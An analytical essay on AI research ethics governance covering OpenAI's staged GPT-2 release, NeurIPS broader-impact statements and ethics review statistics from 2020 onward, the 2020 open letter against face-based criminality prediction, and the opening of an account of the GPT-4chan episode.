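OpenAI now regards its caution as excessive. Its *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) attributes the decision to an old belief that powerful AI would arrive in a sudden leap, which had led the company to treat weak systems with "outsized caution". Miles Brundage, who had helped to plan the release and later ran policy research at OpenAI, disputed this on X, writing that nothing about the staged release had depended on expecting a leap and that many security experts had thanked OpenAI at the time. He conceded that publishing everything at once would probably have been fine, but argued that nobody could have known this in February 2019. Nolan reports that Brundage also feared the company was now demanding overwhelming proof of danger before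 it would slow down. Brundage was defending his own work, but he is right that a harmless outcome doesn't prove that a precaution was foolish.

Jack Clark, who was also behind the decision, has been more critical of it. *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) quotes his view that AI researchers have a poor record of predicting when harms will arrive and how severe they will be. Willison noted that by then anyone could train a comparable model for about $20. In the longer extract in *GPT2 five years on*, Clark is wary of licences and other strong government powers that rest on such predictions. He still supports one proposal from the original announcement, that governments should monitor what AI systems can do.

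In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), Irene Solaiman, the lead author of OpenAI's 2019 report, observed that some experts still recommended staged release, but that it fails if the model leaks. In 2022, Stability AI at first let people use its image generator, Stable Diffusion, only on the company's own servers. Someone leaked the model itself within twelve days.

Anthropic revived the argument in April 2026, when it restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* judged that Anthropic had much better evidence than OpenAI had in 2019, because the model had found thousands of vulnerabilities in operating systems and browsers. *Behold Mythos!* (2026) reported that some months later Anthropic launched a successor, along with a version with safeguards for general use. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos* (2026), the psychologist Gary Marcus, a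 frequent critic of the industry, took this as proof that the original warning had been a media stunt like OpenAI's. But a company that delayed a dangerous model to add safeguards would also release it eventually, so the later launch can't settle whether the warning was sincere.

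## Impact statements and ethics review at NeurIPS since 2020

In February 2020, NeurIPS began requiring everyone who submitted a paper to include a statement on the consequences of their work. The statement was much shorter than the 11,000 words Connor Leahy had chosen to write eight months earlier on the consequences of publishing his model. The call for papers also allowed the organisers to reject sound research on ethical grounds, which they did four times that year. In 2021 they made the written statements optional and rejected one paper from the main part of the conference for ethical reasons.

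### The 2018 proposal and the 2020 rule

In 2018 Brent Hecht and eleven colleagues published "It's Time to Do Something" on a blog of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM). They proposed that researchers discuss the harms of their work as well as its benefits when they submit it for peer review. According to *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021), the proposal's goals included openness about the effects of research and more work on reducing the bad ones. The proposal needed no new institution, because researchers already had to satisfy reviewers to get published.

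NeurIPS linked to the proposal when it introduced its own rule, which required authors to add a *broader impact statement* on the possible ethical and social consequences of their work. *The recent NeurIPS call for papers requires authors to include a statement* (Ofer, 2020) quotes the instruction to discuss "both positive and negative outcomes". The organisers argued in their announcement that machine learning had become so pervasive that researchers should consider "potential nefarious uses and the consequences of failure" (quoted in Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021, *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements*). The statement did not count towards the page limit, and researchers with very theoretical papers could write that it did not apply to them.

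Authors found it hard to tell how a bad impact statement would affect their paper's chances. The conference's FAQ said that no paper would be rejected solely because of its statement, but the call for papers let the organisers reject work that reinforced unfair bias or whose main purpose was harm. Nanayakkara and colleagues think these two texts conflict, though both could hold if the first was about the statement and the second about the research itself. Still, reviewers had to check the statement, and a careless one could have drawn their attention to a problem in the paper.

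### Thirteen papers in the first year

A paper with an ethical problem went through these steps in 2020:

1. The ordinary reviewers read it and could flag a concern, such as undue risk of harm or improper use of data.
2. If its technical reviews were strong, the organisers passed it to a pool of 22 ethics reviewers, who were experts in fields such as AI policy and fairness. Flagged papers with weak reviews went no further.
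3. The original reviewers, the area chair, a senior area chair and the program chairs discussed the ethics reviewers' assessment.
4. The organisers accepted the paper, rejected it, or accepted it on conditions. In the last case the area chair had to check the final version.

Only thirteen papers reached the second step. The organisers rejected four and accepted seven on conditions, according to a report quoted in Computational Complexity's *The Ethics Board* (2021). Some authors had to thoroughly rewrite their impact statements, and others make changes such as removing a problematic dataset.

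NeurIPS received 9,467 submissions that year, according to *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025), so the four rejections on ethical grounds were about one in 2,400 submissions. That understates the risk for good papers, since about four in five submissions failed anyway. The conference accepted 1,899 papers, so ethical objections kept out roughly one in 480 of the papers that would otherwise have been accepted.

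The organisers called the process a success. Computational Complexity, a blog about theoretical computer science, conceded that the four authors might have broken professional rules or relied on biased data, but objected that outsiders could not know which criteria the organisers had used. It also warned that a conference could, without meaning to, start rejecting papers for unwelcome questions or results. The secrecy also makes it impossible to find out whether the four authors changed their work or published it elsewhere.

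### What authors wrote in 2020

Two teams studied the statements in the accepted papers. Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, collected all but one of them, 1,898 in total, and measured features such as length and word choice. Nanayakkara and colleagues read a random sample of 300 and sorted their contents into themes.

The average statement was 169 words long. The shortest was "Not applicable". The longest, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, which won one of that year's best paper awards. Some of that paper's authors had worked mainly on questions such as misuse and fairness.

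About 10% of authors in effect declined to write a statement. The share was 25% for theory papers and 1% for papers on the social aspects of machine learning. Three-quarters of the theorists wrote something even though the rules excused them, which is probably the best evidence that the requirement made people think. But in a survey of 50 researchers by Grace Abuhamad and Claudel Rheault, which both teams cite, the vast majority had spent less than two hours on their statements and almost half had spent less than one.

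Some impact statements named specific harms. A paper on predicting disease from genes warned that its scores were more accurate for people of European ancestry and could widen gaps in health. Another, on planning community health workers' visits, admitted that automated calls might replace some of those workers. Other statements were vaguer. One ended by noting that any reinforcement learning method might have military uses, adding, "Our work is no exception." A few denied that the work could do any harm.

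The most common theme in the sample was efficiency, which appeared in 30% of the statements and is usually a selling point. Bias came up in 24%, privacy in 19%, environmental effects in 10%, and jobs in 6%. Ashurst and colleagues found the same emphasis on benefits when they counted words. Synonyms of "positive" appeared 4.6 times per statement on average, and synonyms of "negative" 3.6 times. The team calls this a crude measure. A statement can say that a method could help hospitals without using any of the counted words, so the real emphasis on benefits may be larger.

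Neither study could show that anyone had changed a project. Both covered only published papers, so they would have missed a researcher who abandoned a project after thinking about its consequences. Most statements looked back on finished work, and Nanayakkara and colleagues concluded that authors had probably written them last. The organisers had announced the rule when many projects were already well advanced. In about a quarter of the sample, authors mentioned who should prevent the harm. Some accepted responsibility themselves, while others passed it to the companies and practitioners who would use the method, or to policymakers.

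### The checklist and the single rejection of 2021

The next year's organisers concluded that authors wanted more guidance and more freedom in how they discussed ethics. They replaced the compulsory section with a *checklist* of questions that authors answer and attach to the paper, including whether others can reproduce the results and whether the authors have discussed possible negative effects on society. Leaving out such a discussion was no longer a reason for rejection.

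Far fewer authors wrote an impact statement in 2021 than in 2020. *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews* (Liu, Nanayakkara et al., 2022) searched the 2021 papers for phrases such as "societal impact" and found a discussion in 768, or 33%. A separate study found that about 90% of the 2020 papers contained at least an attempt at one. The two studies used different methods, but that is unlikely to explain such a large drop. Apparently, two-thirds of authors would not have written a statement if the rules had not required it.

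At the same time, the ethics review expanded to cover every flagged paper, including those with no chance of acceptance, because the chairs wanted all authors to benefit from the comments. Bengio, Raji and colleagues (2021), in *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process*, called the reviews "educational, not prohibitive". They had recruited 105 ethics reviewers and planned for two of them to read each flagged paper. Authors could see the ethics reviews and reply to them.

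Ordinary reviewers flagged 265 of 9,122 submissions, or 2.9%. The chairs accepted eight papers with ethical conditions, and all eight eventually appeared. They rejected one paper (0.01% of submissions, a quarter of the 2020 rate) because its authors could not realistically have made the necessary changes before the final-version deadline. The conference's separate track for datasets, which joined the scheme late, rejected another paper partly on ethical grounds.

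The 2020 call for papers allowed organisers to reject papers for ethical reasons, and they did so four times, although Liu and colleagues date this power to 2021.

If the certainty of punishment matters as much as Nagin's review of crime research suggests, a one-in-9,000 risk would deter hardly anyone. But the chairs weren't trying to frighten people, so it is fairer to judge the reviews by whether they found the right papers and improved them.

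### Reviewers rarely flagged the same papers

Reviewers often failed to flag the right papers. Only 8 of the 265 flagged submissions had a flag from more than one reviewer. The experiment in which two committees separately judged the same 882 submissions allows a better check. One committee flagged 23 and the other flagged 22, but only 3 papers were on both lists. Random selection would have produced an average overlap of about 0.6 papers (23 × 22 / 882), so the committees did better than chance.

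When two ethics reviewers read a flagged paper, both found no ethical problem in about 35% of cases. If a third of all flags were false alarms, each committee would have had about 15 genuine flags, and the other committee would have caught 3 of them. By this rough estimate, a committee had about a one-in-five chance of noticing a real ethical problem in a paper. The counts are so small that the true chance could easily be twice or half that.

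Ethics reviewers also disagreed with one another on about 26% of the papers that two of them had read, one seeing an ethical issue and the other not. They would have disagreed on about half if each had decided by coin toss.

Bengio and colleagues traced many false alarms to reviewers who had flagged papers simply because they disliked them, for presenting results badly, for example. Other reviewers had reported plagiarism, which the review form wrongly listed as a matter for ethics reviewers. The chairs also reported that 16% of flagged papers were accepted, against 25.6% of all submissions. This gap is hard to interpret because weak papers may have attracted both flags and rejections.

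Late in the process the chairs searched the submissions for certain words. They found papers that used datasets that their makers had withdrawn for ethical reasons, such as Tiny Images, and papers on generating faces and on surveillance that no reviewer had flagged. A text search takes little effort and is nearly certain to detect a withdrawn dataset. NeurIPS published a list of such datasets the following year, and its code of ethics now permits their use only for audits and criticism. Such rules can help contain a withdrawn dataset, because a dataset that nobody can publish with loses much of its value to researchers even if copies survive.

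### What the ethics reviewers asked for

Liu and colleagues also read all 96 public ethics reviews, which covered 50 papers, nearly all of them accepted. Reviewers had flagged another 215 papers that were not accepted, and the ethics reviews of those papers stayed private.

Ethics reviewers suggested adding material in 64 of the 96 reviews and removing something in 6. They recommended identifying or discussing an issue more fully in 49 reviews and taking steps to reduce the harm in 26. One reviewer suggested cutting an experiment that predicted whether people were attractive. Another wanted a team to stop using the Tiny Images dataset. The team agreed to replace it and explained that they had used the dataset only because an earlier conference paper had.

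Authors answered 56 of the reviews, and every time they were open to adopting at least some of the advice. That is encouraging, but the committee had not yet decided on their papers when they wrote. The organisers checked the changes only for papers accepted conditionally, so for the others there is only the authors' promise.

The impact statements contain less evidence of action. Liu and colleagues analysed a random sample of 231 of the 768 statements they had found. Authors proposed some way of reducing harm in 26 of these and had already carried one out in 5. One of those 5 teams pointed to an algorithm that needed less computing power and therefore less energy, but this may have been the paper's aim from the start. In 33 statements, authors warned about malicious users, whom they could not control. In 18, they argued that theoretical work had no harmful effects.

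Another common defence, which ethics reviewers sometimes accepted, was that a paper shared its problems with its whole subfield and added no new ones. When one team used two large image collections that raised ethical questions, a reviewer replied that the datasets were well established and that one team should not have to answer for them. If every reviewer reasons this way, the dataset stays in use indefinitely, because a conference can only judge one paper at a time. Still, it does seem unfair to punish one team for a habit of the whole field. A rule covering the dataset, like the one on withdrawn collections, avoids both problems.

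### The process since 2022

In 2022 the conference added a draft code of ethics, which it formally adopted the next year. *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* (Luccioni, Raji and colleagues, 2022) reports that the review process still produced many false alarms. In the main track, 115 of the 419 flagged papers came without a category of concern, so the chairs had to check them by hand, and they found no apparent ethical problem in 103. The datasets track had a higher share of real problems. The chairs confirmed issues in 31 of its 81 flagged papers and considered four severe enough to recommend rejection or conditional acceptance, but they left the final decision to the track's organizers.

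The main-track figures below come from the organisers' reports. The 2020 row counts only papers that also had strong technical reviews, so it isn't comparable with the others. The 2022 row uses the total that NeurIPS (2023) gave a year later, which is lower than the 419 that Luccioni and colleagues reported.

| Year | Submissions | Flagged for ethics review | Rejected on ethical grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
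| 2020 | 9,467 | 13 | 4 |
| 2021 | 9,122 | 265 | 1 |
| 2022 | 10,411 | 362 | No figure in the chairs' report |
| 2023 | 12,345 | 395 | No figure in the chairs' report |

In 2023, reviewers flagged 11% of submissions to the datasets track for ethics review, down from 25% the year before. The chairs were "heartened" by the drop and took it as a sign that researchers were taking ethics more seriously. They may be right, but most of the dataset papers flagged in 2022 had turned out to have no apparent problem, so reviewers may just have become better at using the flag.

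Under the 2026 handbook, authors must complete the checklist, and a paper without it risks rejection before review. A separate section on broader impacts is optional, but authors should still consider possible harms, and any discussion of harms in the main text counts towards the nine-page limit. The code rules out research whose primary goal is to make weapons more lethal. It also says that authors should release models with a high risk of misuse only with safeguards, such as requiring users to agree to a code of conduct.

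NeurIPS asks its ethics reviewers to decide whether a flagged concern is valid, whether there are others, and whether the authors have done enough about them. The authors do not need to remove the risk completely. Ethics reviewers can only advise, but the program chairs may reject a paper on ethical grounds in extreme cases. In its call for volunteers, NeurIPS (2026) stressed that the review "is not a disciplinary or punitive process". It added that when it had rejected papers for gross violations, it had given the authors detailed guidance and invited them to revise and resubmit. Ethics reviews of accepted papers become public only if the authors agree.

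This system could keep up with the conference's growth. In 2023, reviewers flagged 3.2% of main-track submissions. At that rate, they would flag about 980 of the 30,709 submissions in 2026. Reviewing each flagged paper twice would take about 390 volunteers with five papers each, and 396 people volunteered in 2023.

The other two large conferences, ICML and ICLR, have similar arrangements. ICML has a research ethics policy separate from its peer review rules. Its 2024 paper template required an impact statement but offered a ready-made sentence for authors who saw no consequence worth highlighting. ICLR has a code of ethics and in 2025 let authors add an ethics statement outside the page limit. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (2026) reports that ICLR's program chairs screened 190 flagged papers in 2023. It also observes that earlier studies of ethics review at these conferences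 looked at isolated years and did not consider whether the review shapes research.

### Boilerplate

Readers of Ofer's post in February 2020 predicted the most common complaint about impact statements before anyone had written one under the new rule. Gordon Seidoh Worley expected some authors to add "extra fluff sections" and pretend to care about safety, but still thought the rule a small win because it would make safety concerns seem normal. Another commenter cited Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being informative once people try to score well on it.

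Ashurst and colleagues agree that the incentives were poor. The rule set no standard of quality, so authors faced no penalty for writing two dull sentences and had little to gain from a thorough page. Being honest might even have drawn criticism that a vague statement would have avoided. Prunkl and colleagues feared that researchers would come to see ethics as a formality that one paragraph could satisfy.

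Two papers from November 2026 show the kinds of answers the checklist now produces. *What Survival Benchmarks Don't Tell You* justified its entry on broader impacts by describing itself as an analysis of trends in model selection and datasets, which tells a reader nothing about its impact. *MLE Agents*, which concerns AI agents that do machine learning engineering, answered "No" when asked whether it discussed both benefits and harms. It explained that it covered only the benefits, then listed what was missing, including unsafe changes to models and unequal effects on different users. The second answer is more useful, even though it admits that the paper did not do what the checklist asks.

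The NeurIPS handbook tells reviewers that a "no" on the checklist is typically not a reason to reject a paper, and that authors who are frank about possible harms should generally benefit. This removes one motive for evasive answers. It doesn't address authors who don't want to spend time thinking about harms, and NeurIPS no longer requires them to do more than fill in the checklist.

### Review after the work is done

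University ethics boards and funders review a project before it starts, whereas conference reviewers see it after the experiments are over. Prunkl and colleagues list this as one of the main differences between the NeurIPS rule and older forms of review. By the time reviewers see a paper, the researchers have spent months on the work and need the publication. They may also have released it already, since NeurIPS lets them post papers publicly during review. Rejecting a paper doesn't stop people from downloading a model that is already public.

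The organisers reply that the comments are meant to help with the next project as well as the current one. NeurIPS's *2023 Ethics Guidelines for Reviewers* (2023) lists critical feedback to authors as the main goal of the process. For the same reason, Bengio and colleagues sent papers that had no chance of acceptance to ethics reviewers in 2021, although skipping them would have saved considerable effort. The argument is reasonable, but there is little evidence for it. The chairs reported that some authors had made significant improvements, but authors responded to only 31% of the ethics reviews, and nobody checked those authors' next papers.

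Some useful changes are still possible by the time of ethics review. In 2021, ethics reviewers recommended extra experiments, a different dataset, or limits on who could obtain the code and data. The chairs rejected one paper on ethical grounds that year, the only such case, because the repairs would have taken longer than the few weeks available.

### Papers that go elsewhere

A conference can reject only the papers submitted to it. A company that sells a model can announce it on its own website, and rejected authors can submit to another venue. Interviewees in *Reflection, Education, Consistency* (2026), a study of ethics practices at computer security conferences, knew the option of submitting elsewhere as a common argument against rejecting papers on ethical grounds. One junior researcher hoped that if the leading conferences were strict, second-tier conferences would eventually follow.

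NeurIPS in effect accepts that authors will resubmit rejected papers, and by inviting them to revise and resubmit, it tries to make sure the papers improve. That makes sense for a paper with a badly documented dataset. It is a weak response to research that nobody should do, but the chairs have described hardly any such submissions. Authors can fix most of the problems the chairs list, such as missing details about consent.

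Conferences can also penalize a paper without rejecting it. In 2015 the committee of SIGCOMM, an ACM conference on computer networks, debated a paper on internet censorship. Its researchers had tested whether websites were blocked by using the browsers of thousands of people around the world without asking them. The committee published the paper but placed a statement at the top that drew attention to the ethical controversy. Prunkl and colleagues point out that the case showed both that the committee took ethics seriously and that it was hard to enforce a norm on which the field had not yet agreed.

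Ethics reviewers at NeurIPS in 2022 disagreed about whether researchers may train models on anything they can download from a public repository. The chairs decided against requiring approval from a university ethics board because access to these boards varies so much between countries. Luccioni and colleagues wanted the conference to establish norms through guidance, without penalizing authors who were advancing important research. NeurIPS draws authors from dozens of legal systems, so it probably has little choice but to rely on guidance, at least until there is more agreement on the rules.

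### Stanford's review before the money arrives

Luccioni and colleagues also wrote that Microsoft, DeepMind and Stanford had cited the NeurIPS ethics review as an impetus for their own reviews. Microsoft's and DeepMind's schemes are older than the NeurIPS review, so it can't have inspired them to begin. The claim could be true of Stanford's Ethics and Society Review, which published its first results in 2021.

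That scheme avoids the problem of timing, because it holds back the grant money until applicants have discussed the risks with its panel. In Stanford's survey, 58% of respondents reported an effect on their research. The closest NeurIPS figure is from Liu and colleagues, who found 5 statements out of 231, or 2%, in which authors had already done something to reduce a harm. These figures exaggerate the difference between the two schemes, because a survey picks up small influences that researchers remember, while a study of short paragraphs misses any change that the authors did not mention. But a large difference is plausible, because an applicant can replace a dataset by rewriting a sentence, while a researcher who has finished a paper may have to run every experiment again.

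Asking researchers early about the effects of their work isn't enough by itself. Prunkl and colleagues describe an experiment in which a British research funder required nanoscience applicants to list the possible environmental, health and social risks of their projects. Very few mentioned the environment, and none mentioned future effects on society. Most wrote about minor hazards such as laboratory safety, and in interviews they said they felt "out of their depth". The applicants who went further had brought in specialists from other disciplines. Stanford's panel provides such specialists to everyone, which may matter as much as its control over funding. In Abuhamad and Rheault's survey, only 16% of the researchers had sought outside help with their NeurIPS statements.

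The drawback of panel review is the labour it takes. Stanford's panel had only 41 proposals to discuss in its first year, but discussing every paper submitted to NeurIPS in 2026 would have meant 84 a day, every day of the year.

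## The open letter against predicting criminality from faces, 2020

In June 2020, a few months after NeurIPS announced its impact statements, researchers published an open letter asking the publisher Springer not to print a paper on recognising criminals by their faces. More than 2,400 people eventually signed it. Springer replied that an editor had already rejected the paper. The organisers also wanted all publishers to refuse similar studies, but such studies have kept appearing.

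### The press release

On 5 May 2020 Harrisburg University, in Pennsylvania, announced that its researchers had built software that could tell whether someone was a criminal "based solely on a picture of their face". It claimed the software was 80% accurate and had "no racial bias". The opening of the announcement, reproduced in Improbable Research's *Software that predicts whether you look like, and so will be, a criminal* (2020), named two professors, Nathaniel Ashby and Roozbeh Sadeghian, and Jonathan Korn, a doctoral student and former New York police officer. The university said their paper, "A Deep Neural Network Model to Predict Criminality Using Image Processing", would appear in a Springer book series.

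The announcement gave hardly any detail. Sadeghian said that "minute features" in a picture were highly predictive of criminality, but Techdirt's *Harrisburg University Researchers Claim Their 'Unbiased' Facial Recognition Software Can Identify Potential Criminals* criticized the lack of a link to the research. Techdirt also noted that the university switched between predicting who "is" a criminal and who is "likely going to be" one, which are different tasks.

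People on Twitter mocked the claims, and the university soon deleted the announcement. Ashby told a reporter that the team would draft a new one to address the concerns, according to Vice's *University Deletes Press Release Promising 'Bias-Free' Criminal Detecting Algorithm*.

### The letter's argument

The historian Theodora Dryer called on Twitter for an open letter, and a group of scholars and activists began writing one in a shared document. They named themselves the Coalition for Critical Technology, dated the letter 22 June and publicised it the next day, a few weeks after a police officer killed George Floyd in Minneapolis. IBM, Microsoft and Amazon had just ended or partly suspended their face recognition products. The letter had about 1,700 signatures within days. It had 2,435, the highest count on record, when two organisers gave an interview for Radical AI's *Resistance Against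 the Tech to Prison Pipeline*.

Their argument had four steps:

1. Arrest and court records show what police and judges did: whom they arrested, whom they convicted and how long the sentences were.
2. At every stage, the justice system treats people of colour more harshly than white people in similar situations.
3. A program that learns from these records therefore learns the prejudices behind them, and cannot be neutral.
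4. When a respected publisher prints such work, it makes the work look scientific and encourages police to use it.

The evidence for the second step is extensive, at least in the United States, and the third follows if a program can detect race, or anything correlated with it, in a photograph. But the organisers went further and wrote that no unbiased system was possible because "the category of 'criminality' itself is racially biased" (quoted in Legal IT Insider's *Heavyweight AI research group says using biometric data to predict criminality is inherently discriminatory*). The first three steps don't establish this, because some records are probably more distorted than others. Police have much more discretion over drug possession than over murder, for example.

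Bowyer, King and colleagues (2020), in *The "Criminality from Face" Illusion*, give a reason to distrust the category "criminal" that doesn't depend on race. They imagine five photographs of one man: before he thinks of committing a crime, after he decides to, after he does it, in prison, and after his release. To label them, a researcher must say when the man became a criminal, but his face doesn't change at that point. The law also varies by place and time. Marijuana use is a crime in some American states and legal in others, and marital rape became a crime state by state between the 1970s and the 1990s.

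### How biased labels produce a good score

A program can predict convictions well without being able to predict who commits crimes. In a hypothetical city of 10,000 people, one in ten people in both the minority and the majority has committed a crime, but the police catch 80% of the minority's offenders and 5% of the majority's.

| | Minority | Majority |
|---|---|---|
| Residents | 2,000 | 8,000 |
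| Offenders | 200 | 800 |
| Residents with a conviction | 160 | 40 |
| Residents without a conviction | 1,840 | 7,960 |

A researcher collects photographs of the 200 convicted people and of 200 random residents without a conviction, about 38 of whom belong to the minority. Suppose the program learns only to recognize members of the minority, and calls them all criminals. It is right about 160 of the convicted people and 162 of the others, an accuracy of about 80%. If the researcher could test it on 200 actual offenders and 200 people who had never offended, it would be right about 40 of the offenders and 160 of the others, no better than tossing a coin.

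This gap in policing is exaggerated, and a smaller one would give a lower score. But the researcher's test cannot reveal the problem because it compares the program's answers with the same distorted records. A check for racial bias that relied on those records would have the same weakness.

The distortion doesn't have to involve race. In 2016 Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang, two researchers in China, posted a paper reporting 89.5% accuracy at predicting criminality from identity photographs of Chinese men. Genetic Literacy Project's *Resurrection of phrenology* (2020) points out that police, judges and juries also react to faces. If they are more likely to convict men who look like criminals, a program can learn which faces they distrust.

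The source of the photographs can inflate a score even more. In early 2020, M. Hashemi and M. Hall reported 97% accuracy in the *Journal of Big Data*. Their "criminals" were all scans of printed police mugshots, while their "non-criminals" came only from five other collections. Bowyer and colleagues argue that the program probably learned to recognise scanned prints, or some other trace of how the pictures were made or stored.

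They tested this idea with a simple program that used only the directions of edges in an image. They trained it on 60% of a set of 1,721 mugshots and 1,721 ordinary photographs from another collection, and it scored 95.86% on the rest. They then ran it on 689 faces from a third collection, expecting almost none to belong to convicted criminals, and it classified 63% of them as criminal.

Bowyer and colleagues proposed that venues reject any paper in which the images for each label come from different sources. A reviewer could check this in a few minutes by reading the description of the data. But the rule wouldn't solve the problem the coalition raised, because a researcher could photograph everyone in the imaginary city with the same camera and still get a misleading 80%. The Harrisburg researchers did not release their paper, so nobody outside the review process can say whether it had either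 flaw.

### Had Springer already rejected the paper?

The coalition asked Springer to rescind its offer to publish the paper and to explain how it had evaluated the submission. It also wanted Springer to condemn the use of criminal justice statistics to predict criminality and to admit its part in encouraging such work. It asked all publishers to refuse similar studies.

Springer at first said only that it had rejected the paper after peer review. On 25 June it added, in a statement to VentureBeat, that "at no time was this accepted for publication". The authors had submitted the paper to a conference whose proceedings Springer was to publish. The series editor had decided to reject it on 16 June and had told the authors on 22 June.

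If these dates are right, the letter did not cause the rejection, because the editor had decided six days before the letter's date. The university's account is compatible with this. *Concerns Rise Over AI Racial Bias as Facial Recognition "Predicts Criminality"* (Katz, 2020) reports that the university said only that the publication had since decided against printing the paper. Springer spoke of rejecting the "final paper", so the conference may have accepted an earlier draft, which would explain why the university thought publication was settled. This is a guess, and Springer keeps its reviews confidential.

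The ridicule in May could still have mattered, because by 16 June the editor and reviewers had had six weeks to hear about it and may have read the paper more sceptically as a result. The first deletion of the announcement also came well before the letter. VentureBeat reported in June that the university had published the same text again, so the letter may have prompted a second deletion.

Springer did not publish the paper, but it refused to explain the decision. The organisers told Radical AI that none of their demands had been fully met.

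### What happened to the authors

There is no public sign that the university disciplined anyone. Its statement defended academic freedom and its staff's right to pursue ideas "that can be viewed from different ethical perspectives", but said their research did not necessarily reflect the university's views. An undated profile on Harrisburg University's website lists Korn as a doctoral candidate who expected to finish in 2022. Ashby would not tell VentureBeat how the team had changed the paper. The university and one of the authors refused to give a reporter a copy, according to MIT Technology Review's *AI researchers say scientific publishers help perpetuate racist algorithms* (2020). The paper seems never to have appeared in print, and its authors lost some reputation.

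Hashemi and Hall, who had no connection to Harrisburg, had already published their paper. Readers had connected the two studies by 11 May, when Improbable Research added a link to Hashemi and Hall's. They retracted it later that year, explaining in their *Retraction Note* (2020) that they had not asked their ethics committee to approve a study using human biometric data. They did not mention the flaws in the data. If they had asked, the committee might well have allowed the study under the American exemption for publicly available information.

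The organisers also reported that at least one person who had done similar research read the letter, admitted to having "messed up" and regretted contributing to that research. They did not name the person, so nobody else can check the story, but it is the only reported case of the letter changing a researcher's mind.

### The case against such letters

The signatories had not seen the paper they were judging. As one Techdirt reader pointed out, press offices exaggerate, and the paper might have made more modest claims than the announcement. The organisers replied that they objected to a whole line of research and did not need this paper's details. That is a fair answer for the claim that a face reveals criminality, which the authors had endorsed in their own quotations, but a weaker one for the demand about this particular paper. The coalition asked Springer to withdraw an offer that Springer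 says it never made, and a private enquiry might have cleared that up.

Letters to publishers can also replace expert judgement with a count of signatures. An editor who gives in to 2,000 people over a bad paper will find it harder to resist 2,000 people over a good but unpopular one. The organisers answered that publishers already influence what researchers study. Chelsea Barabas, who co-wrote the letter, told MIT Technology Review that race science keeps returning "because publishers publish it". Editors reject papers every day, and agreeing to refuse a discredited kind of study doesn't oblige them to accept every later petition.

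Academic freedom is a better argument against the demand that all publishers refuse such research than against the demand that Springer not publish this paper. Freedom to do research doesn't include a right to a place in a particular book, and Wu and Zhang had shown that anyone could post such a paper online. The coalition did not ask the university to punish its staff, and the organisers avoided discussing the authors. The statement on GPT-4chan two years later, by contrast, named one man. But if every publisher agreed to refuse a topic, it would seriously harm the careers of researchers who worked on it, even if one of them found a sound way to study it.

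Bowyer and colleagues leave more room for such a study. They think the search for criminality in faces is doomed, but they describe experiments that would be more convincing, such as comparing identical twins of whom only one has a criminal record. Editors could combine Bowyer and colleagues' rule with one drawn from the letter, that authors who train a program on convictions must say it predicts convictions. Few papers of this kind would meet both rules, but editors could apply them without banning the subject.

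Wu and Zhang had defended their own paper as meant "for pure academic discussions" and said the outrage baffled them. The Harrisburg team could not claim a purely academic purpose, because the university had advertised its software as a tool for law enforcement.

### Similar papers since 2020

Public condemnation in 2016 had not ended this kind of research. The Intercept's *Troubling study says artificial intelligence can predict who will be criminals* (2016) compared Wu and Zhang's paper with phrenology, the old belief that the shape of a skull reveals character. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a researcher at Google, told Scientific American that Wu and Zhang had relied on the justice system to decide who was a criminal and then called the result free of human bias. The Harrisburg researchers made much the same claim less than four years later.

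In May 2024 Alshahrani, Albarakati and colleagues at Umm Al-Qura University in Saudi Arabia published *Exploring the Feasibility of Neural Networks for Criminal Propensity Detection*, which reported 93% accuracy at telling "criminal" from "non-criminal" facial features. They had compared photographs of prisoners in Illinois with an unrelated collection of faces, the design that Bowyer and colleagues had warned against. The Saudi team cites that warning, but describes it as demonstrating the potential of automated systems to detect criminal tendencies. It also summarises Hashemi and Hall's results without mentioning the retraction, though it acknowledges the danger of bias and calls for more research on it.

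The same month, a Springer journal published Sivanagireddy, Jagadeesh and Narmada (2024), *Identification of criminal & non-criminal faces using deep learning*. Its abstract describes a program that picks out criminal faces in surveillance footage, but doesn't make clear whether the program matches faces against known offenders, as ordinary face recognition does, or judges people by their looks. If the program judges people by their looks, Springer published the kind of study the coalition had asked it to refuse.

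Other researchers look for different traits in faces. *AI, Entrepreneurs, and Privacy* (2024) reports that a program was better than people at identifying entrepreneurs from photographs. In an abstract reproduced in barnoldlaw's *AI Magic* (2024), the philosopher Mel Andrews and two colleagues describe a recent resurgence in such face-reading and call it pseudoscience.

Some recent work is more careful. *Knowing You at First Glance* (2026) presents *GlanceFace*, a system that predicts what personality a face suggests to other people. Its developers warn that this is not the person's real personality and that nobody should use the system for high-stakes decisions. Bowyer and colleagues had insisted on the same distinction. People often agree about which faces look trustworthy, but their agreement doesn't make them right. The developers may have learned this caution from the controversies,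 or from psychologists, who had studied first impressions for years.

Nobody has counted the papers that predict criminality from faces before and after 2020, so the letter may have discouraged some researchers without anyone knowing. Most of the signatories the organisers described were technology workers or scholars in fields such as law and sociology, and their disapproval probably means little to a team that publishes in a minor journal on another continent. A reviewer who applied Bowyer and colleagues' rule would have stopped the Saudi paper, because its authors state that the two sets of faces came from different places.

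## GPT-4chan and the statement condemning it, 2022

On 3 June 2022 Yannic Kilcher, a Swiss machine learning researcher with a popular YouTube channel, revealed that he had trained a language model on posts from an abusive 4chan message board and let it post there disguised as ordinary users. He also made the model available for download on Hugging Face, which blocked it within about ten days. By 5 July, 360 people had signed a statement saying that his actions deserved censure. As far as the public record shows, no employer, conference or ethics board punished him, and the following year NeurIPS published a paper he had co-written.

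### What Kilcher built

4chan is a website where people post anonymously. Its "politically incorrect" board, /pol/, is notorious for racism and conspiracy theories. Kilcher started with GPT-J, an open language model from EleutherAI, the collective that Connor Leahy had helped found. He *fine-tuned* it, meaning he trained it further on a narrower set of texts until it imitated them. Mellor (2022), in *‘This breaches every principle of human research ethics’*, reports that Kilcher used 134.5 million posts from three and a half years of /pol/. Academics had already collected and published them. In his video, Kilcher said the resulting model was good "in a terrible sense".

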